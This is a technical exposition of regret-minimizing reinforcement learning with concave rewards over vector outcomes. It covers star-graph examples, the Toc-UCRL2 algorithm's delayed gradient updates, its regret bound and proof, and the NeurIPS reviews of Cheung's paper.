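The expected scalar reward of a step plus the expected change in head start is therefore at most φ. Over T steps, the expected total reward exceeds Tφ by at most the difference between the head starts of the first and last states. Any two head starts differ by at most (L‖1‖ + φ)D, because a learner in the worse state could travel to the better one in D expected steps, losing at most L‖1‖ + φ in each. Since φ is at most L‖1‖, this difference is at most 2L‖1‖D, which gives the theorem. Badanidiyuru and colleagues used a similar argument for knapsacks, with the value of the remaining supplies in place of the head start.

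A learner can exceed opt for a while. Suppose n states form a one-way ring with a single action in each, and only state 1 gives a reward of 1. The long-run average reward is 1/n. A learner who starts in state 1 has collected two rewards after n + 1 steps. For n = 10, that is an average of 2/11, or about 0.18, compared with a benchmark of 0.1. If instead every state in the first half of the ring gives a reward of 1, a learner who stops halfway round is ahead of the benchmark by n/4 in total, however many laps it has completed. Its average reward after T steps then exceeds the benchmark by n/(4T), so the theorem's dependence on D/T is of the right order.

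Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies*, had already studied the state-action frequencies that arbitrary policies produce. They worked with weakly communicating processes, which may also contain states that are transient under every policy.

### A star with two leaves

To show that stationary policies can fail to reach opt, Cheung uses a star-shaped process. The smallest version has a centre and two leaves. At leaf 1 the learner can stay, which produces (1, 0), or go to the centre. At leaf 2 it can stay, which produces (0, 1), or go to the centre. From the centre it can go to either leaf. All moves between states produce (0, 0), and a trip from one leaf to the other takes two steps, so D = 2. The reward is

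g(w) = 1 − ½(|w₁ − ½| + |w₂ − ½|).

Let u be the fraction of steps that earn nothing and d the difference between the two coordinates of the average. The reward then simplifies to

g = 1 − ½ max(u, |d|).

The best score is 1, which requires the learner to spend half its time on each leaf and almost no time travelling. The occupancy measure for this puts 1/2 on each leaf's "stay" action. It includes no time for trips between the leaves, and it satisfies the constraints because staying enters and leaves the same state.

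If the learner turns this measure into a stationary policy by the unichain recipe, it stays at whichever leaf it reaches first. Its average outcome is then (1, 0) or (0, 1), and its score is 1/2. The recipe fails because the policy has two recurrent classes, one at each leaf, and the starting state and first move determine which one the learner enters.

Suppose instead that the learner leaves each leaf with probability ε at every step and tosses a fair coin at the centre. A visit to a leaf lasts 1/ε steps on average, of which the last earns nothing, and then comes one step at the centre. The unrewarded fraction is 2/(1/ε + 1) = 2ε/(1 + ε), and the two coordinates are equal in the long run, so the score is

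1 − ε/(1 + ε) = 1/(1 + ε).

This is about 0.91 for ε = 0.1 and 0.99 for ε = 0.01. The learner can get arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing a small enough ε, but at ε = 0 the score drops to 1/2.

No other stationary policy reaches 1 either. If a policy keeps visiting both leaves, it spends a fixed positive fraction of its time travelling, so u stays above zero. If it eventually visits only one leaf, then |d| = 1 − u, so the larger of u and |d| is at least 1/2 and the score is at most 3/4. Cheung states that any stationary policy has regret of constant order. The constant depends on the policy, and no positive constant works for all of them.

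Finite memory doesn't help, because a policy with finite memory is a stationary policy in a larger process whose states are pairs of a location and a memory setting. In the long run, it still either travels a fixed fraction of the time or stops visiting one of the leaves. A policy that reaches 1 has to make its visits longer and longer.

A stationary policy can fall short partly because it chooses afresh each time it visits a state. If both outcomes have equal weights, going to leaf 1 and staying there is optimal, and so is going to leaf 2 and staying there. A learner who chooses between these two plans at each step wastes time travelling. Ortner, in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, proved that such mixing is harmless for a scalar reward if every state is reachable from every other under every policy. He also gave a communicating process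 with two states where mixing is harmful. In each state, one action stays and earns 1, while the other earns nothing and moves to a random state. A policy that stays in one state and moves in the other is optimal, since it soon reaches the state where it stays. Combining the "move" actions of two such policies gives a policy that never earns anything.

### Stationary policies come close in every communicating process

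The star is typical in one respect: in any communicating process, stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to opt. To see this, let x* be an optimal occupancy measure, and let x_u be the measure of the policy that chooses uniformly among the actions in every state. This uniform policy can get from any state to any other, so it has one recurrent class and visits every state. Now mix the two measures:

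x_η = (1 − η) x* + η x_u, for a small η > 0.

The constraints are linear, so x_η satisfies them too. Because x_η is positive for every state and action, the policy that the unichain recipe derives from it takes every action with positive probability in every state, and again has one recurrent class. The policy's long-run frequencies therefore equal x_η. By concavity, the policy's score is at least (1 − η) opt + η g(w_u), where w_u is the average outcome of the uniform policy. If g lies between 0 and 1, the loss is at most η.

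In the star, the uniform policy exits a leaf with probability 1/2. Mixing it in with weight η gives a policy that exits with probability η/(3 − η), which is one of the earlier policies with a small ε.

This argument applies in the limit of a very long run. A policy with a small ε takes a long time to balance the two outcomes, because each visit lasts about 1/ε steps and its length is random. After T steps, with εT large, the coordinates typically differ by about √(2/(εT)). The fraction of steps spent travelling is about 2ε, and the loss is half the larger of these two quantities. If the learner knows T, the best ε is of order T^(−1/3), and the loss is then of the same order. The learner can do better by planning when to travel instead of leaving at random.

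### How often to switch

In a star graph where a trip between leaves takes D steps, a learner that makes N trips by time T spends a fraction of about DN/T of its time travelling. Each visit to a leaf lasts about T/N steps, so a single visit near the end can shift the average by about 1/N. Making more trips increases travel time but reduces this imbalance.

If the number of trips is N = T^α and D is fixed, the loss from travel is of order T^(α−1) and the imbalance is of order T^(−α). These are equal at α = 1/2, where both are of order 1/√T. When D also varies, the best number of trips is about √(T/D), and the loss is of order √(D/T).

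Cheung proves that this trade-off is unavoidable in the star. For any α between 0 and 1 and large T, a learner that switches at least T^α times has regret of at least order 1/T^(1−α) at time T. A learner that switches less often may waste steps in some other way and have regret of that order at T too. Otherwise, it has regret of at least order D/τ^α at some time τ between T/2 and T.

The part about switching too little follows from the pigeonhole principle. If the learner makes few trips, at least one visit in the second half of the run must be long. During that visit the leaf's share of the average rises by an amount on the order of D/τ^α, so the share can't be close to its ideal value both when the visit starts and when it ends. This holds even if the learner knows the transitions and outcomes exactly, so no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than order 1/√T at all times.

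For the two-leaf star, the following table compares several ways to alternate between the leaves.

| Rewarded steps in successive visits | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | 2/3 in the long run |
| 18, 18, 18, … | 0.95 in the long run |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | falls to about 5/6 at the end of each visit |
| 4, 8, 12, 16, … | at least about 1 − 1/√(2T) |
| one endless visit | 1/2 |

If all visits have the same length, the fraction of steps spent travelling never shrinks. If each visit is twice as long as the last, that fraction goes to zero, but each visit takes up about half of the run so far and leaves the shares at 2/3 and 1/3. Making each visit four steps longer than the last avoids both problems. After n such visits, about 2n² steps have passed. The learner has spent about 2n of them travelling, and the leaves differ by about 2n rewarded steps. Each of these is about 1/n of the total, which gives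 a loss of about 1/(2n), or 1/√(2T) after T steps. After 10,000 steps, the learner has made about 70 visits and the loss is about 0.007.

A learner that is scored only at a known time T can spend half the run at each leaf and switch once. Switching takes two steps, so the loss at T is only 1/T, far below the 1/√(2T) loss of the schedule with growing visits. But the score halfway through is only 1/2, so an anytime regret bound rules this plan out, as in the two-arm example.

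The balance at α = 1/2 also depends on the kink in g, which makes a small imbalance cost an amount proportional to its size. Elsewhere Cheung uses a smooth reward on the same star,

g(w) = w₁ + w₂ − ½[(w₁ − ½)² + (w₂ − ½)²],

which equals 1 − u − (u² + d²)/4. Travel still costs an amount proportional to u, but the imbalance now enters as a square. A learner that knows the process should therefore switch less often, about T^(1/3) times, and its loss is then of order T^(−2/3).

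With a scalar reward, the learner does not need to switch between recurrent classes, because it can go to the best one and stay there. Cheung's 2019 algorithm has to control how often it switches while it is still learning the process, and it does this by delaying its gradient updates.

### Moves that can't be undone

Without the communicating assumption, stationary policies can fall short by a fixed amount. Suppose the learner starts in state A, where it can either stay and receive (1, 0) or move to state B. Once in B, it receives (0, 1) forever. The reward g is the same as in the star, and the convex program again has value 1, achieved by spending half the time in each state.

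A stationary policy moves from A to B with a fixed probability q at each step. If q is zero, the policy stays in A forever. If q is positive, however small, the policy eventually moves to B and spends nearly all of a long run there. Every choice of q therefore gives long-run frequencies of all A or all B, with a score of 1/2, rather than anything closer to an even split.

Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to stay in A forever or move to B. Its expected frequencies are 1/2 each. This policy isn't stationary, because its action in A depends on the initial toss. It would score 1 if g were applied to the expected frequencies, but each run scores only 1/2 in the long run. No policy can do better at all large times, because a learner must eventually leave A to avoid the average (1, 0), and its average then converges to (0, 1).

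Much of the earlier work on non-stationary policies was about expected frequencies. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984) considers average rewards with linear constraints on the frequencies. In a general multichain process, where a policy can have several recurrent classes, the optimal policy is randomised and non-stationary. The paper gives an algorithm to compute this policy and conditions under which a stationary policy is optimal.

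*Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Krass and Vrieze, 2002) gives a simpler form for such policies. To achieve any feasible vector of target frequencies, the learner starts with one stationary policy and decides at random at each step whether to switch to another, so it must remember whether it has switched. In the example with A and B, it could start with "stay in A" and have a total probability of 1/2 of ever switching to "move to B".

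In the star, a learner that switches once at random can also have an expected frequency of 1/2 at each leaf. But every run would end at one leaf and score 1/2 in the long run, so the learner has to keep switching to do well on each run.

Atia, Beckus and colleagues (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, instead looked for stationary policies that maximise an average reward while keeping the long-run frequencies of certain states within given limits. They point out that the approach of Krass and Vrieze needs an exact target for the frequencies, that the switch may never happen, and that the marker isn't part of the original process. In one of their examples, a solution of the linear program splits the time evenly between two self-loops, but the policy derived from it stays in the state where it starts, which is the same failure as in the star.

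They restrict the search to policies whose frequencies do match the solution. They first find the terminal components of the process, which are sets whose states are all reachable from one another and which no policy can leave. One class of policies takes every action in these components with positive probability, so each component becomes a single recurrent class. A communicating process is one terminal component, and the mixed policies derived from x_η belong to this class of policies. In the example with A and B, the only terminal component is B, so all of these policies end up there and still cannot meet a target of spending half the time in A.

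Taking every action can reduce reward, so Atia and colleagues also consider policies that leave some actions out as long as every state in a terminal component remains recurrent. A larger set of policies only requires each component to contain one recurrent class. For this set, their algorithm solves the linear program and checks whether the states the solution uses are connected. If a group of states has no path to the rest of its component, the algorithm adds a constraint that forces the learner to leave the group with positive frequency, then solves the program again. In the star, the first solution would consist of two separate self-loops, and the added constraints would force trips between the leaves. The algorithm always finishes, but the policy it finds may not be the best in the set.

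In these searches, the best score may also be unattainable, because the frequencies of some actions must be positive but should be as small as possible. Atia and colleagues instead require these frequencies to be at least a small constant and accept a correspondingly small loss.

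## The 2019 algorithm: optimistic planning with delayed gradient updates

A learner that doesn't yet know the process has to find the routes between useful states before it can decide how often to take them. Cheung's algorithm, Toc-UCRL2, uses UCRL2 for this, an algorithm from Jaksch, Ortner and Auer's 2010 paper *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. UCRL2 maximises a scalar reward in a communicating process. Some stationary policy is optimal for that problem, and the difficulty is finding it without wasting too many steps.

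### UCRL2 and extended value iteration

UCRL2 divides the run into episodes and follows one stationary policy in each. At the start of an episode, the learner uses all its data to compute, for every state-action pair, a confidence interval for the mean reward and a set of plausible transition probabilities. With high probability, these contain the true values for every pair. Among all policies and all processes consistent with these sets, the learner finds the combination with the highest long-run average reward and follows that policy. If the policy earns less than planned, the new data correct the estimates that were too optimistic.

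Ordinary value iteration computes u_i(s), the most reward a learner can expect to collect in i steps from state s. Extended value iteration does the same, but it also picks the most favourable plausible transitions. It starts with u₀(s) = 0 and repeats

u_{i+1}(s) = max over a of [ r̃(s, a) + max over plausible p of Σ p(s′) u_i(s′) ],

where r̃(s, a) is the upper end of the reward interval.

The inner maximum is easy to compute when each transition probability has its own interval. The learner starts every probability at its lower limit, then raises them to their upper limits in decreasing order of u_i until the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, with values 10 and 0, and each has an estimated probability of 1/2 that could be off by up to 0.2. The optimistic value is then 7 instead of 5.

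After many iterations, u_i grows by nearly the same amount in every state, and that amount is the optimistic long-run average reward. The procedure stops when the growth differs between states by less than a set tolerance. This happens after finitely many iterations if the plausible transitions include those of a communicating process. The maximising actions then form the policy.

An episode ends when the learner has used some state-action pair as often within it as in all earlier episodes together. The count for a single pair can double only about log₂ T times in T steps, so there are at most SA(1 + log₂ T) episodes, where S is the number of states and A the average number of actions per state. The two-leaf star has six state-action pairs, so a million steps contain at most about 126 episodes. The policy stays fixed within each episode because a learner that replanned at every step might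 keep changing its destination before arriving anywhere.

UCRL2's total regret is of order DS√(AT), up to logarithms. After N uses of an action in a state, the estimated distribution over next states is off by about √(S/N). This error adds at most about D√(S/N) to the regret at each step, because with rewards between 0 and 1, starting in one state rather than another changes the total reward by at most about D. Summing √(S/N) over all steps gives about √S · √(SAT), and multiplying by D gives the bound. Each change of policy adds about D, but the total is small because there are few changes.

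### Toc-UCRL2 step by step

Cheung turns the problem with vector outcomes into a sequence of scalar problems that UCRL2's planner can solve. In the Frank-Wolfe version, the dual vector θ is minus the gradient of g at the average outcome so far. The learner chooses a gradient threshold Q in advance. Each episode goes as follows.

1. Record the start time τ and the number of times the learner has used each state-action pair. Compute confidence intervals for every coordinate of the mean outcomes and for every transition probability.
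2. Freeze the current dual vector θ_τ. For each pair, set the scalar reward to the largest value of −θ_τ·v(s, a) that the intervals allow.
3. Run extended value iteration with these rewards, to within 1/√τ of the optimum, to get a stationary policy.
4. Set a running total Ψ to zero.
5. At each step, take the policy's action, observe the outcome vector and the next state, and compute the new dual vector θ_{t+1}. Leave the policy as it is, but add the distance ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_τ‖ to Ψ.
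6. Start a new episode when Ψ exceeds Q, or when the learner is about to use a pair that it has already used as often in this episode as in all earlier ones.

The dual vector θ balances the outcomes, because −θ gives more weight to outcomes that have fallen behind. The algorithm learns as UCRL2 does, through confidence intervals, an optimistic planner and the doubling rule. The threshold keeps the weights fixed for a while, so the learner changes destination less often and spends less time travelling.

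Ψ adds up the distances at all steps of the episode, so even a small change in the weights ends the episode if the learner keeps using the old weights for long enough. The loss at each step from using old weights is at most proportional to the distance at that step, so limiting the sum limits the total loss from delay in an episode.

The confidence intervals are slightly different from UCRL2's. If v̂ is the observed mean of a coordinate after N uses, the radius is

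√(2v̂c/N) + 3c/N, with c = log(12KSAτ²/δ).

The radius for a transition probability has the same form. Since it depends on the estimate, once N is large, an event with an estimated probability of 1% gets a much narrower interval than one estimated at 50%. This replaces the factor S in UCRL2's regret with √(ΓS), where Γ is the largest number of states that any one action can lead to. In the star, Γ is 1.

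Frank-Wolfe needs a smooth g. When g has kinks, Cheung uses the gradient-descent update from the dual algorithm of Agrawal and Devanur, but replaces the optimistic estimate with the observed outcome. Because the step size shrinks like t^(−2/3), faster than the usual t^(−1/2), the weights change more slowly and fewer episodes end by reaching the threshold.

### Replanning at every step

If Q is 0, the learner replans with new weights as soon as the average changes. The conference version of Cheung's work, *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning with Vectorial Feedback and Complex Objectives* (Cheung, 2019), shows what goes wrong on the two-leaf star, even for a learner that already knows the process. Let the reward be

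g(w) = 1 − ½[(w₁ − ½)² + (w₂ − ½)²],

so that the weight on each outcome is 1/2 minus its average so far.

The leaf that is behind always has the higher weight, and the planner sends the learner there however small the difference is. The planner maximises a long-run average, and its plan has the learner stay at the new leaf forever, so the two-step trip does not lower the plan's value. But the learner stays for only one rewarded step, because that step evens out the two outcomes or puts the new leaf ahead, and the next plan sends the learner back.

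Each cycle takes six steps, with one rewarded step at each leaf and two trips of two steps. The average outcome approaches (1/6, 1/6), which scores 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. The best score is 1, and a longer run does not close the gap.

In this example, the learner leaves when the two outcomes are tied. If it stayed at its current leaf instead, each visit would have two rewarded steps and the average would approach (1/4, 1/4), but the loss would still be 1/16. Longer trips increase the loss. With one rewarded step per visit and trips of D steps, the loss is (D/(2D + 2))², which is about 0.21 for D = 10.

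### Replanning only when a count doubles

When Q is infinite, only the doubling rule ends an episode. Suppose the learner has taken n rewarded steps at each leaf and now goes to leaf 1. It stays until it has taken n more, which brings the two leaves' shares to 2/3 and 1/3. Under the new weights, it then goes to leaf 2 for n steps, which makes the shares equal again. The next two visits last 2n steps each, and the two after that last 4n steps each.

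As with the doubling visits in the previous section, the learner spends almost no time traveling, but the imbalance keeps returning. After every visit to leaf 1, the score is back at about 1 − 1/36, or 0.97. Because this happens at later and later times, the learner has no anytime regret bound.

Cheung argues more generally that if the learner changes policy only about SA log T times, a single stay at one leaf can take up a fraction of the run of order 1/(SA log T). He gives a lower bound of this order on the regret. Even regret this small would shrink too slowly to satisfy a bound of the form c/T^α.

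### A run with an intermediate threshold

Now let Q be 0.7, which is close to the Lipschitz constant of this reward. Suppose a learner knows the process and is at leaf 1 after 1,000 steps. Of those steps, 470 were rewarded steps at leaf 1, 490 were rewarded steps at leaf 2, and 40 were spent travelling. The next four episodes are as follows.

| Episode starts after step | Weights on the two outcomes | Destination | Travel steps | Rewarded steps | Average at the end |
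|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.030 and 0.010 | leaf 1 | 0 | 45 | (0.493, 0.469) |
| 1,045 | 0.007 and 0.031 | leaf 2 | 2 | 45 | (0.472, 0.490) |
| 1,092 | 0.028 and 0.010 | leaf 1 | 2 | 47 | (0.493, 0.469) |
| 1,141 | 0.007 and 0.031 | leaf 2 | 2 | 47 | (0.472, 0.489) |

In the first episode, the gradient is about 0.0007 from its frozen value after one step and about 0.007 after ten. After 21 steps, leaf 1 has overtaken leaf 2, and a learner with Q = 0 would leave. This learner stays for another 24 steps, until the gradient's distances from its frozen value, summed over the steps, exceed 0.7. At the end of the fourth episode, the learner's score is about 0.9996.

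The visits grow longer during the run. After n steps at a leaf, the gradient has moved by about 0.7n/t, so the distances add up to about 0.35n²/t. This sum reaches 0.7 when n is about √(2t), which is 45 steps when t is 1,000 and about 1,400 when t is a million. When t is a million, the learner spends about one step in 700 travelling, and a visit shifts the average by about a thousandth. For other values of Q, the length of a visit is of order √(Qt).

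The learner arrives at this schedule without any rule about leaves or trips. It decides when to end an episode using a threshold that depends only on the gradients of g, so the same procedure applies to any communicating process.

A learner that doesn't know the star behaves less regularly at first and makes many moves that a learner with full knowledge would avoid. With δ = 0.05, an action that has always produced (0, 0) must have been used about 65 times by step 1,000 for its confidence intervals to rule out a mean of (1, 1). Until then, the planner treats a move between states as if it might produce both outcomes at once, which would be better than staying at either leaf.

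### Why the policy keeps changing

If the learner followed one policy forever, its average outcome would approach that policy's long-run average, and the distance between the new and the frozen gradients would approach a constant. Unless this constant is zero, the sum of the distances eventually exceeds any finite Q. In the star, staying at leaf 1 moves the average toward (1, 0), and staying at leaf 2 moves it toward (0, 1). The gradient at either point differs from the gradient at any balanced average, so every visit to a leaf eventually ends.

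If g is linear, its gradient never changes and Ψ stays at zero. The algorithm is then UCRL2, apart from the form of the confidence intervals, and as the estimates improve it can settle on a policy that is optimal for the scalar reward.

Delaying updates helps only when the learner has to move between states to reach useful actions. With a single state, the learner can switch actions freely, but the algorithm still delays its updates and plays one arm for a while before changing to another, so it doesn't reduce to the Frank-Wolfe algorithm of Agrawal and Devanur.

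### The NeurIPS version and its experiments

The version that Cheung presented at NeurIPS 2019, a machine learning conference, uses only Frank-Wolfe updates, and he calls it TFW-UCRL2. It follows the same steps but covers a narrower family of rewards,

g(w) = (1/K) · [Σ L_k w_k − (L₀/2) · dist(w, U)²],

where U is a convex target set, the numbers L_k are fixed weights on the outcomes, and L₀ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for missing the target. If U requires outcome k to average at least ρ_k, the current weight on that outcome is L_k plus L₀ times its shortfall, all divided by K.

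In the experiments, the goal is to visit each state with a given frequency. The outcome vector has a 1 for the current state and zeros elsewhere, and the score falls as the squared distance between the actual and target frequencies grows. Cheung simulated three processes of different sizes, with 25 runs for each setting.

In one experiment he varied Q from about 0.01 to 100 and measured the regret after 100,000 steps. Very small and very large values led to high regret, as the star example suggests, while a broad range in between worked well. The default value, which comes from the theoretical analysis, wasn't the best in practice.

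With the default Q, the regret of TFW-UCRL2 fell toward zero as the run grew longer. A policy that chose actions uniformly at random had constant regret. The TFW-UCRL2 curves fluctuated slightly, which Cheung attributes to the threshold, since keeping old weights can temporarily lower the score.

The largest process was a star with a centre and 12 branches. The target frequencies were 0 for the centre and 1/12 for each branch. No policy can meet these targets, so Cheung compared the learner's frequencies with the best achievable values. All 13 observed frequencies converged to these best achievable values.

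These simulations support the claims that the threshold matters and that the method converges. They give little evidence of how it compares with other learning algorithms, because the only baseline was the random policy. In one of the three reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, the reviewer asked for a comparison with earlier methods that have only asymptotic guarantees and need stronger assumptions about the process, but the published experiments don't include one.

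### The reviewers and the word "multi-objective"

Another reviewer objected to the paper's claim to address multi-objective optimisation. In that field, one result dominates another if it is at least as good in every objective and better in at least one. The reviewer didn't see why maximising g would respect this ordering, and asked for a real problem that the model describes.

The objection is correct for many choices of g. For example, if the target is exactly 1/2 for both outcomes, an average of (0.6, 0.6) scores lower than (0.5, 0.5). This scoring is reasonable when the outcomes are visit frequencies, but not when they are rewards to be maximized.

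The NeurIPS meta-review recommended publication but agreed that "multi-objective" in the title could mislead readers, and suggested a different title. The published title of Cheung's paper uses "complex objectives" instead, and the paper's abstract describes the goal as maximising an aggregate reward function. The abstract on the proceedings page still describes the agent as aiming to optimise multiple objectives at once.

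The paper also gives a case where g respects dominance. If every target is 1 and there is no linear term, raising any coordinate brings the average closer to the target, so no achievable average dominates the best one. The same holds for lower targets if no policy can exceed them.

The reviewer who raised this objection also couldn't tell what the gradient threshold was for, and considered the technical contribution marginal because concavity makes the problem similar to one with a scalar reward. The failure at Q = 0 addresses both points because it shows that solving a series of scalar problems isn't enough without delaying the gradient updates.

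The meta-review also asked for a comparison with Rosenberg and Mansour's *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (2019). The published paper points out that their learner, unlike Cheung's, returns to a fixed state after a set number of steps, and that their objective applies to each of these runs separately.

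## What the delay costs: the regret bound and its proof

The gradient threshold saves travel, but the learner then acts on outdated weights. Cheung's main theorem bounds the combined loss in any communicating process with diameter D, for a reward g that is L-Lipschitz and β-smooth. With high probability, the regret of Toc-UCRL2 with Frank-Wolfe updates is, at every time T, at most of order

√β · (√Q + LD/√Q) · ‖1‖^(3/2) / √T + L‖1‖D√(ΓSA) / √T.

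‖1‖ is again the size of a vector of K ones, SA is the number of state-action pairs, and Γ is the largest number of states that any action can lead to. The bound omits logarithmic factors and terms that shrink like 1/T.

The part with √Q comes from outdated weights, which add more regret when the threshold Q is high. The part with LD/√Q comes from changes of policy. A low threshold causes many changes, and after each one the learner may need D steps to reach the states that the new policy visits most. The last term comes from learning the outcomes and transitions, and it doesn't depend on Q. It is UCRL2's regret multiplied by L‖1‖, with √(ΓS) in place of S.

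For the two-leaf star with the reward from the worked run, L is 0.71, β is 1, ‖1‖ is 1.41 and D is 2. With Q = L, the delay and the policy changes together contribute about 4.2/√T to the regret bound, and learning contributes about 4.9/√T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

No algorithm can improve on the rate 1/√T for all smooth rewards, because these include linear rewards. For linear rewards, worst-case total regret is at least of order √(DSAT), a bound that *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) restates. The learning term exceeds this bound by a factor of √(DΓ) when L‖1‖ = 1.

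### Choosing the threshold

Each episode can lose about Q‖1‖ through outdated weights and about LD‖1‖ through the change of policy. The best threshold, Q = LD, makes these losses equal and reduces the factor √Q + LD/√Q to 2√(LD). But the learner doesn't know D, so Cheung sets Q = L, which makes the factor √L(1 + D).

The difference is small when trips are short. For D = 2, the factor is 3√L instead of 2.8√L. For D = 100, it is 101√L instead of 20√L, about five times as large.

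Even then, the whole bound may hardly change, because the learning term is also proportional to D. With Q = L, the learning term is the larger of the two whenever LΓSA exceeds β‖1‖, as it usually does unless g curves very sharply or the process is very small. The choice Q = L also doesn't depend on T, so the guarantee holds at every time and the learner doesn't have to guess the length of the run.

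### Following the score from step to step

The proof starts like the one for Frank-Wolfe. Let v* be the average outcome of the best occupancy measure, so that g(v*) = opt. One more step moves the average by (V_t − V̄_{t−1})/t. Since g is smooth, its tangent plane at the old average predicts the new score with an error of at most β‖1‖²/(2t²):

g(V̄_t) ≥ g(V̄_{t−1}) + (−θ_t)·(V_t − V̄_{t−1})/t − β‖1‖²/(2t²).

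Now write V_t − V̄_{t−1} as (v* − V̄_{t−1}) − (v* − V_t). By concavity, (−θ_t)·(v* − V̄_{t−1}) is at least opt − g(V̄_{t−1}), which is the regret before the step. Rearranging and multiplying by t gives

t·Reg(t) ≤ (t−1)·Reg(t−1) + β‖1‖²/(2t) + (−θ_t)·(v* − V_t).

Adding these inequalities from t = 1 to T yields

T·Reg(T) ≤ β‖1‖²(1 + ln T)/2 + Σ (−θ_t)·(v* − V_t).

The curvature of g therefore adds only about log T / T to the per-step regret. The rest comes from the sum, which compares the learner's outcome at each step with v* under the current weights.

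In the star with the reward w₁ + w₂ − ½[(w₁ − ½)² + (w₂ − ½)²], both weights are close to 1 when the average is near (1/2, 1/2). A travel step then adds about 1 to the sum and a rewarded step adds about 0, so the sum is roughly the number of steps spent travelling. In the worked run, g had no linear term and the weights were only about 0.03 and 0.01. A travel step added about 0.02, so the score could reach 0.9996 after fewer than 1,200 steps. The theorem bounds every weight vector by L, so its bound does not improve when the weights shrink near the optimum.

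### Old weights, wrong estimates and changes of plan

The learner chose its policy for the frozen vector θ_τ, not for θ_t, so the proof first replaces one by the other. This adds two errors:

(θ_t − θ_τ)·V_t and (θ_τ − θ_t)·v*.

Each term is at most ‖1‖ times the distance between the two dual vectors. Within an episode, these distances add up to at most Q, because the learner ends the episode when their sum exceeds Q. Outdated weights therefore add at most 2Q‖1‖ to the regret per episode.

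We still need to compare v* with the learner's outcomes under the frozen weights. When the confidence intervals hold, the planner's optimistic average reward φ̃ is at least −θ_τ·v*, because the planner maximizes over a set that includes the best occupancy measure with the true outcomes and transitions.

The learner doesn't earn φ̃ at every step. On a trip it may earn nothing for a while, but it gets closer to a state where it will earn more. The planner measures this progress by giving each state a head start γ̃(s), as in the proof of the benchmark. For the action that the policy chooses,

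φ̃ ≤ r̃(s, a) + [max over plausible p of Σ p(s′)γ̃(s′)] − γ̃(s) + 1/√τ,

where r̃ is the optimistic scalar reward and 1/√τ is the planner's tolerance. A low reward is acceptable if the expected head start rises enough.

If the estimates were exact, the changes in head start would cancel along an episode, apart from random fluctuations and the difference between the head starts of its first and last states. A new policy changes the head starts, so a learner who has just arrived at leaf 1, the best state under the old policy, may now be in the worst one. Since head starts differ by at most L‖1‖D, the learner can lose at most that much each time the policy changes.

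Uncertainty about transitions also raises φ̃ above what the learner can achieve. After N uses of an action, the error in the estimated probability p̂(s′) of a next state s′ is about √(p̂(s′)/N). At most Γ of these estimates are positive, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the errors add up to at most about √(Γ/N). Each unit of error can change the estimated future value by L‖1‖D. Summing 1/√N over all steps gives at most a constant times √(SAT), as in UCRL2.

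With M for the number of episodes up to time T, the totals are as follows, again up to logarithms.

| Source of loss | Total over T steps |
|---|---|
| Outdated weights | Q‖1‖M |
| Changes of policy | L‖1‖DM |
| Estimates of the outcomes, and their noise | L‖1‖√(SAT) |
| Estimates of the transitions, and their noise | L‖1‖D√(ΓSAT) |
| The planner's tolerance | √T |

Only the losses from policy changes and outdated weights depend on M. If M grew in proportion to T, as it does when Q = 0, the bound would not shrink as T increases.

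### Why episodes get longer

After n steps of an episode that starts at time τ, the new outcomes make up about n/τ of the average. The average has then moved by at most 2‖1‖n/τ, and smoothness limits the movement of the gradient to 2β‖1‖n/τ. Adding up these distances over the first n steps gives at most 2β‖1‖n²/τ. An episode that ends because this sum exceeds Q must therefore last at least

√(Qτ / (2β‖1‖)) steps.

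If Q, β and ‖1‖ all equal 1, the bound guarantees at least about 71 steps for an episode that starts at step 10,000 and 707 for one that starts at step 1,000,000. Actual episodes can be longer. For the star after 1,000 steps, the bound guarantees 16 steps, while the episodes in the worked run had at least 45.

To count the episodes, write the minimum length as c√τ. An episode then moves the start time from τ to at least τ + c√τ, which raises its square root by nearly c/2. By time T the square root has reached √T, so there can be only about 2√T/c such episodes, or

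√(8β‖1‖T/Q).

Cheung's proof uses 32 instead of 8, and adds a constant, to cover the early episodes. If all three quantities equal 1, the simpler count gives about 2,800 episodes over a million steps. The doubling rule adds at most SA(1 + log₂ T) more episodes.

Multiplying the count by (Q + LD)‖1‖ and dividing by T gives

√β · (√Q + LD/√Q) · ‖1‖^(3/2) / √T,

up to a constant, which completes the proof. A fourfold increase in Q halves the number of episodes but quadruples the damage that outdated weights can do in each, so their total damage doubles.

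With a single state, the delay cannot reduce travel between states, so its only effect is to raise the Frank-Wolfe part of the regret from about log T / T to 1/√T. In the NeurIPS version, Cheung notes that the total still matches the bandit bound of Agrawal and Devanur in order, because learning the arms already contributes 1/√T.

The omitted terms can matter in large processes. One of them, of order L‖1‖DS²A/T, exceeds the learning term until T is about S³A/Γ, ignoring logarithms. With 100 states, five actions per state and ten possible next states per action, this threshold is about 500,000 steps.

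The rate for smooth rewards is the same in problems that restart after a fixed number of steps, even though the learner doesn't have to travel between distant states to balance the outcomes of a single long run. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) gives an algorithm that comes within ε of the best value after about 1/ε² restarts, up to an error that depends on the class of policies.

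### Rewards with kinks

If g isn't smooth, a small change in the average can turn the gradient completely, and the count of episodes fails. For such rewards θ comes from online gradient descent on the losses g*(θ) − θ·V_t, and the argument for bandits carries over:

regret ≤ (total regret of the gradient method)/T + (1/T) · Σ (−θ_t)·(v* − V_t).

The table of losses still applies to the sum, but the speed at which the weights move now depends on the step size.

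Let the step size be L/(‖1‖t^a) for some a between 1/2 and 1. The gradient of the loss has size at most 2‖1‖, so θ moves by at most 2L/t^a per step. By the same calculation as before, an episode that starts at τ and ends at the threshold lasts at least √(Q/(2L)) · τ^(a/2) steps. The number of episodes is then at most of order T^(1−a/2), and they add regret of order T^(−a/2) per step.

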